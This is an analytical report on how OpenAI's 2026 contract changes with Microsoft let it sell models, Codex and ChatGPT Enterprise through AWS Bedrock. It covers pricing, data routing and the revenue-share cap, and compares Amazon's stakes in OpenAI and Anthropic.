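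The dispute mixed up two products, Frontier and the runtime. Frontier was supposed to stay on Azure, and AWS could have sold it without hosting it. Microsoft would then have had a weak objection, because it had said on 27 February that it expected partnerships of this kind. The runtime was the harder case because it was built specifically to run on Bedrock.

In Network World's *OpenAI’s $50B AWS deal puts its Microsoft alliance to the test* (2026), Scott Bickley of Info-Tech Research Group called the stateless–stateful distinction a "loophole" that OpenAI was trying to exploit. He found the agreement convoluted and thought its unclear boundaries were probably deliberate. He pointed out that if Frontier only coordinated agents and sent their requests to a model on Azure, Microsoft would be paid for that use. Bickley told early customers to proceed with caution but expected the companies to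 settle.

OpenAI could reasonably argue from the joint statement that if Azure's exclusivity covered every call to a model, Microsoft had no need to limit it to "stateless" APIs. Microsoft could argue equally well that if saving each conversation in a small database, which is easy to add, made a product stateful, any cloud company could have sold OpenAI's models and its exclusivity would have been worth almost nothing. A court would probably have had to decide how much a product must do beyond calling the model to fall outside the exclusivity.

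Semafor's *Microsoft's options to rein in OpenAI* (2026) asked why Microsoft cared so much about exclusivity when it could let AWS sell the models and take a cut. Microsoft said it was already entitled to a cut, because OpenAI's revenue-share payments had always covered OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds. Exclusivity was worth more because a customer that came to Azure for OpenAI's models also paid Microsoft to run them, and might go on to buy storage, databases and security there.

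Microsoft also had reasons not to sue. It owned more than a quarter of OpenAI, and a lawsuit could have hurt the value of that stake shortly before a possible stock-market listing. The Financial Times noted that the dispute could worry investors in that listing. Microsoft never sued, and the two companies announced a new agreement 40 days after the report.

### The terms of the April amendment

OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same short list of terms on 27 April.

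| Subject | October 2025 agreement | Since 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where OpenAI can offer its products | API products on Azure, with a few exceptions; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, but first on Azure |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, non-exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel confirmed AGI | The same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap |
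| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | A share of revenue from OpenAI products it resold | None |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | A further $250 billion | No change announced |

The change to the licence may matter as much to AWS as OpenAI's freedom to use any cloud. AWS runs the models it sells on Bedrock on its own service, so it probably needs a licence from OpenAI to offer OpenAI's models. OpenAI might have had no right to grant one while Microsoft's licence was exclusive, even if the contract had let OpenAI choose its own data centres.

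Under an exception to the Azure-first rule, OpenAI can release a product elsewhere first only if Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what the product needs. Foley sensibly takes this to mean that Microsoft is either unable or unwilling. Taken literally, though, the phrase requires both. Microsoft could then hold up a release by declining to support a product that it was able to support, because OpenAI would still have to ship it on Azure first. Both companies published the same phrase, so it is not a copying error by one of them, but the contract itself may be clearer.

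Neither company has said how long Azure's head start must be. An hour would make little difference to AWS, but if it were three months, customers who wanted the newest model might choose Azure.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) describes the central trade as Microsoft giving up its exclusive sales right in return for no longer paying OpenAI a revenue share. Two days later, Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella told analysts that the company had a leading model royalty-free until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it". Neowin's *Microsoft Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026) reports that he also stressed Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and OpenAI's value as a large customer. Chief financial officer Amy Hood welcomed the predictability of OpenAI's payments, according to Stocktwits' *Why Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Feels ‘Very Good’ About New OpenAI Deal*.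 Under the old terms, those payments could have stopped as soon as the panel confirmed AGI.

Foley was right that the amendment mostly gave Microsoft's approval to what OpenAI was already doing with AWS and Google, but this understates what AWS gained. Before 27 April, AWS had no undisputed right to sell plain API access to OpenAI's main models, except to national security customers. Most of its customers had been asking for that access.

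David Berry, one of Foley's colleagues at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, saw benefits for both companies. Microsoft could offer whichever models were best and reduce its dependence on OpenAI, while OpenAI would have to compete for a place on each cloud. Another colleague, Wes Miller, thought the change might ease regulators' concerns about customers becoming locked in to Microsoft.

Microsoft's income from OpenAI has kept growing without exclusivity. It recorded $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments, according to a passage from its annual results quoted in the newsletter Where's Your Ed At. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that it recorded $10 billion from OpenAI in the next quarter, about 11% of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox.

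OpenAI's own revenue that quarter equaled the $10 billion Microsoft earned from OpenAI. If OpenAI paid Microsoft a fifth of its revenue, about $2 billion, under the revenue share, the other $8 billion or so was presumably almost all for Azure services. OpenAI's older AWS contract averages less than $1.4 billion a quarter, so Azure remains OpenAI's main cloud in practice as well as under the agreement.

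### Whether sales through AWS count towards OpenAI's payments

Sales through AWS very probably count toward the revenue share between OpenAI and Microsoft. In February the two companies said the share had "always included" revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud providers. In April they kept the same percentage and announced no exception for those partnerships.

OpenAI owes Microsoft a 20% share, a source told CNBC, according to Quartz (2026). Suppose a customer pays AWS $100 to use an OpenAI model, and AWS keeps $20 and passes $80 to OpenAI. OpenAI would owe Microsoft $16 if the percentage applies to what OpenAI receives, or $20 if it applies to the full price. AWS's actual cut is not public, but in either case Microsoft earns money when its largest cloud rival sells OpenAI's models.

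The cap limits how much this helps Microsoft. The Information reported that it was $38 billion, which Reuters could not verify (*OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, 2026). OpenAI's first AWS contract was also for $38 billion, but the sums are unrelated. At a 20% revenue share, OpenAI would reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue.

It is unclear when the companies started counting. If they count from April 2026, OpenAI will have used up about $29 billion of the $190 billion by the end of the year, assuming its revenue stays at the November rate through December. If it then earns the $105 billion it expects in 2027 and at least as much in 2028, it will reach the cap around the middle of 2028. Even if its revenue stays at $50 billion a year, it will reach the cap in early 2030, before the payments are due to end.

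Selling through AWS would then change when Microsoft gets its money but not how much it gets. Each extra sale would bring OpenAI closer to the cap, and once the cap was reached, OpenAI would owe Microsoft nothing on further sales. AWS sales would increase Microsoft's total only if OpenAI's revenue fell well below its current level.

Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* gives an estimate that the cap could save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. This implies that OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without the $38 billion cap, which is 20% of $675 billion in revenue. If revenue instead stayed flat at $50 billion a year from 2027, the cap would save only about $8 billion. The cap is therefore worth much less to OpenAI if its revenue doesn't grow as planned.

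### What remains of AWS's exclusive right to Frontier

The amendment removed Microsoft's objection to OpenAI selling Frontier through other clouds, but it did not remove OpenAI's separate promise to Amazon. Neither OpenAI nor Amazon has announced a change to AWS's exclusive right, so it presumably still exists.

The right is harder to reconcile with the Azure-first rule, because "ship first on Azure" could mean two things. It may mean that OpenAI has to run a new product on Azure before running it elsewhere. In that case there would be no conflict, because OpenAI could host Frontier on Azure and sell it directly while AWS remained the only outside cloud company selling it. This is close to the arrangement the companies described in February.

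But "ship" may also mean that Microsoft can sell the product to Azure customers. Microsoft is a third-party cloud company, so if it sold Frontier, OpenAI would be breaking its promise to AWS. OpenAI would then have to break its commitment to one of the two companies or get one to waive its rights. The first meaning is more likely, because OpenAI's lawyers knew about the Amazon contract when they negotiated the amendment and had just spent weeks dealing with a similar conflict.

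Under that reading, AWS should not have to wait long for Frontier, which was already running on Azure in February. A major new version might count as a new product, but the rule does not explain why AWS has still not announced that its customers can buy Frontier.

Bedrock Managed Agents is harder to reconcile with the Azure-first rule. It went into preview on AWS the day after the amendment, and it runs on AWS's own AgentCore platform, so it could hardly have shipped first on Azure. Microsoft may have accepted that it could not support the service, or the companies may treat the service as an AWS product that uses OpenAI's technology and is therefore exempt from the rule. Its full name, "Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, powered by OpenAI", would be consistent with the second explanation.

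Microsoft could also compete with Frontier without selling it. Its licence covers OpenAI's models and products through 2032, so it may be able to use the same technology to build a similar platform for managing agents and sell it under its own name. AWS's exclusive right covers the distribution of Frontier itself, so it would not obviously prevent this. The right may therefore give AWS little protection against Microsoft, its most important rival here.

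## OpenAI products sold through AWS and models customised for Amazon

The partnership's most visible product is ordinary access to OpenAI's main models on Bedrock. Amazon and OpenAI did not promise this access in February, when Microsoft still had exclusive rights to provide it. AWS announced the models the day after Microsoft gave up those rights.

In VentureBeat's *Amazon’s OpenAI gambit signals a new phase in the cloud wars*, AWS vice president and engineer Anthony Liguori said the April launch included the stateless APIs that developers commonly use, so customers could now move their existing software to AWS without writing anything new.

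### Releases from April to December

Amazon's running record covers most of the model launches through September, and OpenAI announced the products that followed in November and December.

| Date in 2026 | Product | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | OpenAI's latest models and Codex | Limited preview on Bedrock |
| 1 June | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex | General availability |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | General availability |
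| 11 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for cyber defence | Eligible customers only |
| 8 September | GPT-6 Astra | General availability |
| By 1 November | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | On Bedrock |
| 9 November | ChatGPT Enterprise | AWS Marketplace |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Cyber | Eligible customers only |

The name after each number indicates the model's size and price. In the GPT-5.6 family, Sol is for advanced reasoning, Terra costs half as much as GPT-5.5, and Luna is for fast, cheap, high-volume work. Astra is the most capable model in the GPT-6 family. The entry for GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol comes from AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026), a summary of an AWS post. The date for GPT-5.6 Luna is slightly uncertain, because AWS's *GPT-5.6 Luna* gives 13 July.

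At the June launch, AWS offered GPT-5.5 only from its Ohio region, and GPT-5.4 from Ohio and Oregon. OpenAI said the launch also covered GovCloud, AWS's separate regions for US government work, but AWS's launch post did not list those regions.

### How quickly new models reach Bedrock

On 28 April OpenAI was already calling GPT-5.5 its best frontier model. Matt Garman of AWS said that day that the preview included GPT-5.4 and that GPT-5.5 was coming soon, according to Axios. GPT-5.5 went on sale to all AWS customers on 1 June, so most of them waited at least 34 days for it. That roughly matches Quartz's April report that broader availability was expected within weeks.

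Later models seem to have reached AWS sooner after release. Amazon introduced GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September as OpenAI's newest models, so AWS was not a generation behind on those dates. AWS's notices do not give OpenAI's release dates, so the exact delays are unclear.

GPT-6.2 Astra is probably not on Bedrock yet. OpenAI released it on 17 November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists it as available in ChatGPT Work, Codex and OpenAI's API. Two weeks later, OpenAI mentioned "Astra" without a version number in its notice about AWS. The only 6.2 model in that notice is GPT-6.2 Cyber, which OpenAI said was coming soon to Bedrock.

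If GPT-6.2 Astra reached Bedrock late, companies that can buy only through Bedrock would pay more for a weaker model until it arrived. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that the new Astra's token prices are 20% lower than GPT-6 Astra's. The new model also scored 5.2 points higher on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost.

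### How a call to an OpenAI model works

Suppose the retailer from the refund example already uses OpenAI's API to draft replies to customers. To switch to Bedrock, its developers can keep OpenAI's software library and change three settings: the web address, the key and the name of the model. AWS's *Get started with OpenAI GPT-5.5* shows how to do this in a few lines of code. Each call then works as follows:

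1. The retailer's software sends the prompt to Bedrock with a Bedrock key or other AWS credentials.
2. AWS checks whether the retailer's access rules allow the call and records it in an audit log.
3. AWS sends the prompt to a data centre that fits the routing option the retailer has chosen.
4. The model produces the reply. When demand is high, AWS puts requests in a queue instead of rejecting them.
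5. AWS returns the reply and charges for the tokens.

AWS also saves the state of each model call as it runs, so the call does not have to restart after a hardware failure. The stateful runtime protects a whole task rather than a single call.

Since August, customers have had three options for where AWS processes their requests, according to its *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026). They can keep processing in one region, keep it within a larger area such as the United States, or let AWS use any commercial region that offers the model. The last option is the cheapest and handles surges in demand best.

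According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, customers can keep the model's processing in a single region only in Oregon. A bank calling the model from Frankfurt must use global routing, so it cannot keep the processing in Europe. Indian customers face the same limit, but they can keep their data in the country by using GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026) says can run entirely in Indian regions such as Mumbai and Hyderabad. Companies with strict data rules may therefore have to use an older or smaller model.

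When GPT-6 Astra runs with cross-region routing, each output token counts as ten tokens towards the customer's limit per minute, so a 500-token reply uses as much of the limit as a 5,000-token prompt. Customers cannot reserve capacity for this model, so a business with a sudden increase in work may have to wait.

### Who can see the data

AWS does not use customers' prompts and responses to train models or share them with the models' developers, according to AWS's *OpenAI models and Codex on Amazon Bedrock are now generally available*. For GPT-6 Astra, AWS's *Take on your most ambitious work with GPT-6 Astra on Amazon Bedrock* says that using the model "doesn't require you to opt into sharing your data with OpenAI", which would still allow customers to share data voluntarily.

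AWS says controls in the chips prevent even its own operators from reading prompts and replies while the model is running. Automated safeguards do inspect them for misuse and can stop a request, because GPT-6 Astra is the first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's system for classifying dangerous capabilities. AWS keeps the traffic that the safeguards flag for up to 30 days and says only software processes it.

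Most companies will rarely trigger these checks. A security firm is more likely to, because an authorised test of a client's defences can look like an attack. The firm can ask AWS for zero data retention, but only through its account team.

### Prices and AWS spending commitments

AWS matched OpenAI's own token prices for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and the GPT-5.6 models. Whether the prices match for GPT-6 Astra depends on the routing. The table gives AWS's prices per million tokens.

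| Routing and prompt length | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, up to 272,000 tokens | $10 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| One region or area, up to 272,000 tokens | $11 | $1.10 | $55.00 |
| Global, longer prompts | $20 | $2.00 | $75.00 |
| One region or area, longer prompts | $22 | $2.20 | $82.50 |

OpenAI charges $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra after a 20% price cut, which implies that it charged $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra. AWS's global price is the same, but keeping the data in one region or area costs 10% more.

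Prompt length makes a bigger difference to the cost. Reviewing 400,000 tokens of contracts in one prompt and getting a 5,000-token answer would cost $8.38 with global routing. Splitting the contracts evenly between two prompts, each producing a 2,500-token answer, would cost $4.25 in total, but the model could then miss a conflict between a clause in the first half and one in the second.

Large AWS customers often commit to spending a minimum amount in return for discounts, and usually owe the difference if they spend less. Their use of OpenAI's models through AWS counts towards that minimum, so buying there may save them money even if the models cost the same elsewhere.

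Suppose the retailer has committed to spend $10 million at AWS this year but will use only $9.2 million of its services. It also needs $800,000 of OpenAI tokens. If it buys them from OpenAI, it pays $800,000 and still owes AWS the full $10 million. If it buys them on Bedrock, it pays $10 million in total and saves $800,000. A retailer that was going to spend $10.5 million at AWS anyway would save nothing, though it would still avoid negotiating a contract with another supplier.

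AWS receives $10 million either way, but in the first case it also has to run the model on Bedrock and presumably pay OpenAI. It benefits only later, if the retailer uses more of AWS's other services or makes a larger commitment next time.

In *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026), Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, says that cloud companies have "committed customers with large budgets". OpenAI wants to sell to those customers whichever cloud they use. In 2026 it also launched offers on Google Cloud's and Oracle's marketplaces, so customers can buy OpenAI products through those companies as well as through AWS.

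### ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex

ChatGPT Enterprise is a finished product for a company's employees, unlike Bedrock, which mainly offers models to developers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace* says buyers get the same models and features as OpenAI's direct customers, at the same time. They pay through AWS, and "eligible spend" counts towards their AWS spending commitments. The word "eligible" suggests that some purchases may not count.

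Buying ChatGPT Enterprise through the AWS marketplace probably changes only which company bills the customer, not where the product runs. In February OpenAI and Microsoft said that OpenAI's own products would stay on Azure, and neither has announced a change.

Customers who want the model itself to run on AWS can also set up Codex or ChatGPT Work (OpenAI's agent for office tasks) to send its requests to Bedrock. AWS then charges for tokens and requires no per-user licence. A firm where only 30 of 200 programmers use Codex regularly pays for the tokens those 30 use, plus any the others use occasionally.

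### Cybersecurity models

OpenAI sells models for security work to approved customers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Red currently offers GPT-6 Cyber, which is trained specifically for cybersecurity, and Daybreak Blue offers the general models GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Customers use both products to find exploitable flaws in their software and test their defences.

JPMorgan Chase uses the security models on Bedrock to simulate attacks on its own systems, according to Newsroom America. OpenAI is offering eligible companies in essential services $50,000 each in AWS credits. The total budget is $25 million, enough for 500 companies, and the credits expire on 31 March 2027.

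OpenAI is connecting Daybreak to AWS Continuum, a service that finds flaws in code and proposes fixes. Robinhood's security chief said the combination improved the quality of fixes in the company's tests, and Notion's said it helped his team decide which flaws to repair first, but neither gave figures.

### Adoption on Bedrock

OpenAI said on 1 December that its models had "grown faster than any other provider" in less than six months on Bedrock. It did not say whether it was measuring tokens, customers or revenue, what the starting level was, or whether it was comparing percentage or absolute growth.

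Sales that start low can grow by a large percentage without adding much money. In a hypothetical example, if monthly sales of OpenAI's models rose from $2 million to $40 million, they would have grown twentyfold. Another developer whose sales rose from $400 million to $800 million would only have doubled them, but would have added more than ten times as much money. Investors therefore cannot tell from OpenAI's claim how much it earns on Bedrock or whether it has caught up with Anthropic.

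The claim is still believable, because customers had wanted these models on AWS for a long time and could start using them without changing much code. Growing fastest was also a considerable achievement, since the service itself was growing so quickly.

Other public figures reveal little about AWS. OpenAI counted more than 4 million weekly Codex users in April and more than 5 million in June, but these totals include users on every cloud. The customers OpenAI quoted at the June launch were still at an early stage. Autodesk's teams were "evaluating" the models, and Amgen welcomed a new way to "explore and scale" them. JPMorgan's use of the security models is better evidence that large companies are using the models for real work, although neither the bank nor OpenAI has said how much JPMorgan spends.

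### What customising a model can involve

The fifth part of the February deal was for OpenAI models that Amazon's developers could adapt for products its customers use. For a shopping assistant, for example, Amazon could adapt a model in several ways:

- It could send the model instructions and product information with every question. This is the easiest method and leaves the model itself unchanged.
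- It could fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples such as shoppers' questions paired with good answers. This changes the model's weights or adds a small set of new ones.
- It could use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a program or person scores them. The score could depend on whether the assistant found a suitable product that was in stock.
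- It could use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. The small model would cost less to run but would usually be worse at unfamiliar questions.

Cost is a strong reason to use a smaller model. If the assistant answered 10 million questions a day, each with 2,000 input tokens and a 300-token reply, GPT-6 Astra would cost about $128 million a year at its global list price. GPT-6.1 Sol, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, would cost about $26 million. Amazon may not pay list prices, but with a difference this large, it might prefer improving a cheap model for one job to using the best model for everything.

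Amazon and OpenAI have not said how they planned to customise the models or who would do the training. If OpenAI did it, Amazon might have to hand over sensitive data about its shoppers. If Amazon did it, OpenAI would have to give Amazon some way to train OpenAI's most valuable models. The second arrangement might be easier now that AWS runs those models.

AWS said in April that customers could get OpenAI's models through the services they already used for "model access, fine-tuning, and orchestration". But Classmethod's *I Tried Out OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, Now Generally Available on Amazon Bedrock* shows that the Bedrock entry for GPT-6 Astra lists no supported customisation. If Amazon can fine-tune that model for its own products, it has an advantage over ordinary Bedrock customers.

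### Nova, Ergo and Amazon's use of OpenAI models

Amazon can change its own models, including the Nova family, without another developer's permission. For example, it could send routine questions to a cheap Nova model and the hardest ones to a customised OpenAI model.

Amazon's teams can also use Ergo, which Haranas describes as the first open-weight model that AWS developed itself, with a focus on long tasks and software engineering. They can adapt Ergo as much as they like, so they have less need for a customised OpenAI model unless OpenAI's is clearly better at the job.

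AWS Continuum, a product for outside customers, is the closest match to the February promise. AWS plans to use GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Cyber in it, according to Haranas. Bedrock Managed Agents already runs on OpenAI models. But OpenAI also offers these models to other customers, and neither company has described a version made for Amazon. Inside Amazon, AWS's engineers use Codex, and its security teams have used the Daybreak models since at least August.

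Neither Amazon's record of launches through September nor OpenAI's December notice mentions a customised model or names a consumer product that uses OpenAI's technology. Amazon could be using a customised model without announcing it, since the joint collaboration agreement covers services available "to Amazon" as well as those it sells on AWS. Shoppers using an assistant could not easily tell which company's model produced the answers.

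## Amazon as an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's main rival on Bedrock is Claude, Anthropic's model family, and Amazon also owns part of Anthropic. It first invested in Anthropic more than two years before it bought any OpenAI shares. It has invested $18 billion in Anthropic, a little over a third of what it paid OpenAI. But when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion at the offer price.

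### How Amazon invested $18 billion in Anthropic

According to the company database Kando, Amazon first invested in Anthropic in September 2023, with $1.25 billion, and a second investment of $2.75 billion brought the total to $4 billion. By the end of 2025 Amazon had invested $8.0 billion, all of it in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, according to its first-quarter report to the SEC. Part of the notes became nonvoting preferred stock in early 2025, and another part in early 2026.

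In April 2026, Amazon paid $5 billion in cash for new nonvoting preferred shares in Anthropic. It also agreed to make up to $20 billion more available to Anthropic and received an option to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic's later funding rounds. Any use of the option would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount.

Amazon probably used the whole option within weeks. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* puts Amazon's second-quarter investment in Anthropic at $10 billion, twice the April purchase, and AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists $15 billion left on the facility at the end of July. Amazon also paid OpenAI $13.7 billion in the second quarter.

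Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that the remaining $15 billion becomes available in steps of $5 billion, linked to milestones for computing capacity. Amazon reaches a milestone by delivering the capacity, and Anthropic then decides whether to take the money. In return, Amazon now gets shares, within limits on how much of Anthropic it can own. The facility expires 30 months after the listing, in May 2029. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, points out that Anthropic blacked out the capacity required for each step in the public version of the contract.

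### Anthropic's contract with AWS

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion at AWS between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less, it has to pay most or all of the difference. It can leave early only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. The agreement gives Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, according to Spatacco. Anthropic's $110 billion and OpenAI's $138 billion add up to the $248 billion that AIStockWire attributes to Amazon's contracts with the two developers.

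These figures don't show that Anthropic pays far less per gigawatt than OpenAI, because Anthropic's $110 billion is a minimum and its 5 gigawatts are a maximum. If Anthropic uses all the capacity, it will probably spend much more than $110 billion.

For each dollar Amazon has invested, Anthropic has committed to spend at least $6.11 at AWS, compared with $2.76 for OpenAI, so the charge of circular financing is weaker against Anthropic. Anthropic is also in a better position to pay. Its revenue reached $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and it spent 55% of that on compute and infrastructure, whereas a year earlier it spent about twice its revenue on them.

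Like OpenAI, Anthropic buys computing from Amazon's competitors. It has agreed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, though either side can end the SpaceXAI contracts early.

### The stock-market listing and the 12% cap

Anthropic began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling shares at $83 each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, reports from the final prospectus that Amazon held 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the company. At $83 each, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion.

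Amazon also still held convertible notes from loans it made to Anthropic at an early stage. Converting them all would raise its stake to about 3.48 billion shares, or 23.6% of Anthropic, and the extra shares would be worth $128 billion at the offer price. Judging by the values on Amazon's books in September, the notes convert at an average of roughly $3.40 a share, so each dollar of notes was worth about $25 by the listing.

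Amazon can't convert the notes if that would take its stake above 12%. It could waive this cap but chose not to for the listing. The cap and Amazon's 14.6% stake probably use different share counts, which would explain why the stake appears to exceed the cap already. A 14.6% stake implies a total of about 13.3 billion Anthropic shares. The $1.5 trillion valuation that Fortune reported implies about 18.1 billion, presumably because it includes employees' share awards and unconverted notes. On that wider count, Amazon's existing shares are 10.7% of the company.

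If the notes reach maturity unconverted, Anthropic owes Amazon only the amount of the loans, which was $6.2 billion before the listing. The notes are worth far more as shares, so Amazon has a strong reason to convert them before then. To do so, it could waive the cap or sell some of its shares to make room under it. It could also recover the loans by "set-off", meaning it would keep money it otherwise owed Anthropic under their commercial agreements.

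Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest owners, but none of its shares carry votes. They are Class N stock, which is held primarily by strategic business partners and generally becomes voting stock only when they sell it to an unrelated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A company formed by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust elects a majority of the board.

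### The two relationships compared

The value given for the OpenAI stake assumes that the company completes its current funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic's value is based on the offer price.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment so far | $50 billion | $18 billion |
| Further money promised | None announced | Up to $15 billion, as AWS delivers capacity |
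| Amazon's share of the company | About 5.9%, based on the March valuation | 14.6%, or 23.6% with all notes converted |
| Voting power | Probably some | None |
| Value of the stake | About $73 billion | $161 billion in shares, $128 billion in notes |
| Spending committed at AWS | $138 billion, under contracts of seven and eight years | At least $110 billion by April 2036 |
| Right to cancel | Not public | Only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
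| Capacity | About 2 gigawatts of Trainium, starting in 2027, plus Nvidia machines | Up to 5 gigawatts |
| Exclusive rights | AWS is the only outside cloud company allowed to sell Frontier | Azure and Google Cloud also sell Claude |
| Products on Bedrock | GPT models, Codex, and Managed Agents in public preview | Claude models, and Claude Managed Agents in preview |

Amazon paid much more for a much smaller share of OpenAI than of Anthropic because it invested at a later stage. OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before Amazon invested, while Amazon lent most of its early money to Anthropic when that company was worth a tiny fraction of its present value. The OpenAI deal also gave Amazon things it could not get from Anthropic, most importantly the OpenAI models that Bedrock had lacked.

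### The $53.4 billion gain in the second quarter

Amazon (2026) reported net income of $62.6 billion for the second quarter of 2026, more than three times as much as a year earlier. That included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income from outside its operations, mostly from its investments in Anthropic. Amazon recorded the Anthropic gains by raising the value of its shares on its books, without selling any.

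Amazon accounts for its preferred shares under the same rule as its OpenAI shares, so a new observable price changes its net income. It estimates the value of its notes every quarter but records the changes in other comprehensive income, a part of shareholders' equity that does not affect net income.

Anthropic sold new shares in May and June at a valuation of $965 billion, or $58.90 per share after adjusting for a later split. Because the sale set a new observable price, Amazon raised the value of its Anthropic preferred shares by $50.5 billion. The table shows both parts of the stake. The June figures come from INDmoney and the September figures from *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

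| Date | Preferred shares | Notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | $14.8 billion | $45.8 billion | $60.6 billion |
| 31 March 2026 | $32.0 billion | $42.2 billion | $74.2 billion |
| 30 June 2026 | $92.5 billion | $97.9 billion | $190.4 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | $92.5 billion | $146.2 billion | $238.7 billion |

The preferred shares were worth $32.0 billion in March. The $10 billion of purchases and the $50.5 billion revaluation raised that to the $92.5 billion recorded in June. The notes gained even more in that quarter, about $56 billion, but almost none of that gain was included in net income.

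In the third quarter, Amazon's Anthropic holdings rose in value by more than $48 billion. Nearly all of the increase was in the notes, and Amazon adjusted the preferred shares by only $39 million. Its net income still fell slightly, because the same quarter of 2025 had included $9.5 billion of Anthropic gains, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

Investors therefore learn little about Amazon's business from its net income. At an assumed tax rate of 23%, the $53.4 billion added about $41 billion to the second quarter's profit, so Amazon would have earned about $21 billion without it. Sapariya and colleagues recommend operating income, which was $27.5 billion, as a cleaner measure.

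Even the value of the notes is a matter of judgement. Anthropic must record the same notes as debt, and it valued them at $130.5 billion on 30 September, $15.7 billion less than Amazon did. Some difference is normal, because a company takes its own credit into account when it values its debt. Amazon's estimate came to $79.44 a share and Anthropic's to $70.91, both below the offer price in November.

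The listing will probably bring Amazon another large gain in the fourth quarter. Revaluing the preferred shares it held in September from about $56.40 to $83 each would add some $44 billion before tax, though the amount will depend on the share price at the end of December. If Amazon values its Class N shares at the market price from now on, as seems likely, a 20% fall from $83 would cause a paper loss of $32 billion, more than its operating income in the third quarter.

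### The advantages of owning both

Buying a stake in OpenAI made Amazon less dependent on Anthropic's success and gives it some protection if either company takes business from the other, but Amazon still does much better if Anthropic wins. Counting unconverted notes, Amazon has an economic interest in about 19% of Anthropic on the wider share count and about 6% of OpenAI. If $100 billion of value moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, Amazon would gain about $13 billion, and it would lose as much if the value moved the other way. Amazon would need about another 13% of OpenAI, at a cost of about $170 billion, to be indifferent to such a shift.

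Investing in both OpenAI and Anthropic does not protect Amazon against a general fall in the value of AI companies. Both stakes would then lose value, and both developers might struggle to pay AWS.

Trainium gains more clearly. Chips are expensive to design, and Amazon needs enough customers for each generation to cover that cost. If Anthropic were the only very large outside customer, Amazon would be in a weak position whenever Anthropic asked for a lower price or threatened to move to Google's chips. OpenAI's order reduces that danger. It also brings in a second group of expert engineers who will test the chip and ask for improvements, which AWS can build into later versions for everyone. OpenAI will presumably keep its hand-written kernels to itself, so other customers will not get the full benefit of its work.

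Offering both companies' models on Bedrock gives AWS customers a choice. 鲍 reports that Jassy expects many companies to use several models, even within a single application. A retailer might use a Claude model to investigate refund claims and an OpenAI model to write to customers. AWS can run both, so it keeps the retailer as a customer if the retailer later changes its mind about either. AWS could sell both models as an ordinary distributor without owning shares in either company. But the February deal combined the investment with the other contracts, and OpenAI might not have agreed to all of them without the investment.

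### Dividing scarce capacity

AWS is short of capacity, so it may have to decide whether OpenAI or Anthropic gets first use of a new data centre full of Trainium chips.

Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the cloud companies may put their own needs first, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested". In Amazon's case, that phrase almost certainly refers to OpenAI.

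If AWS delivered capacity late, Anthropic would have less computing than planned and could not draw the next $5 billion from Amazon, because that money depends on the delivery. OpenAI already has all of Amazon's investment, so a delay would only leave it short of computing. This would be a reason to serve Anthropic first if Amazon cared mainly about avoiding harm to its customers.

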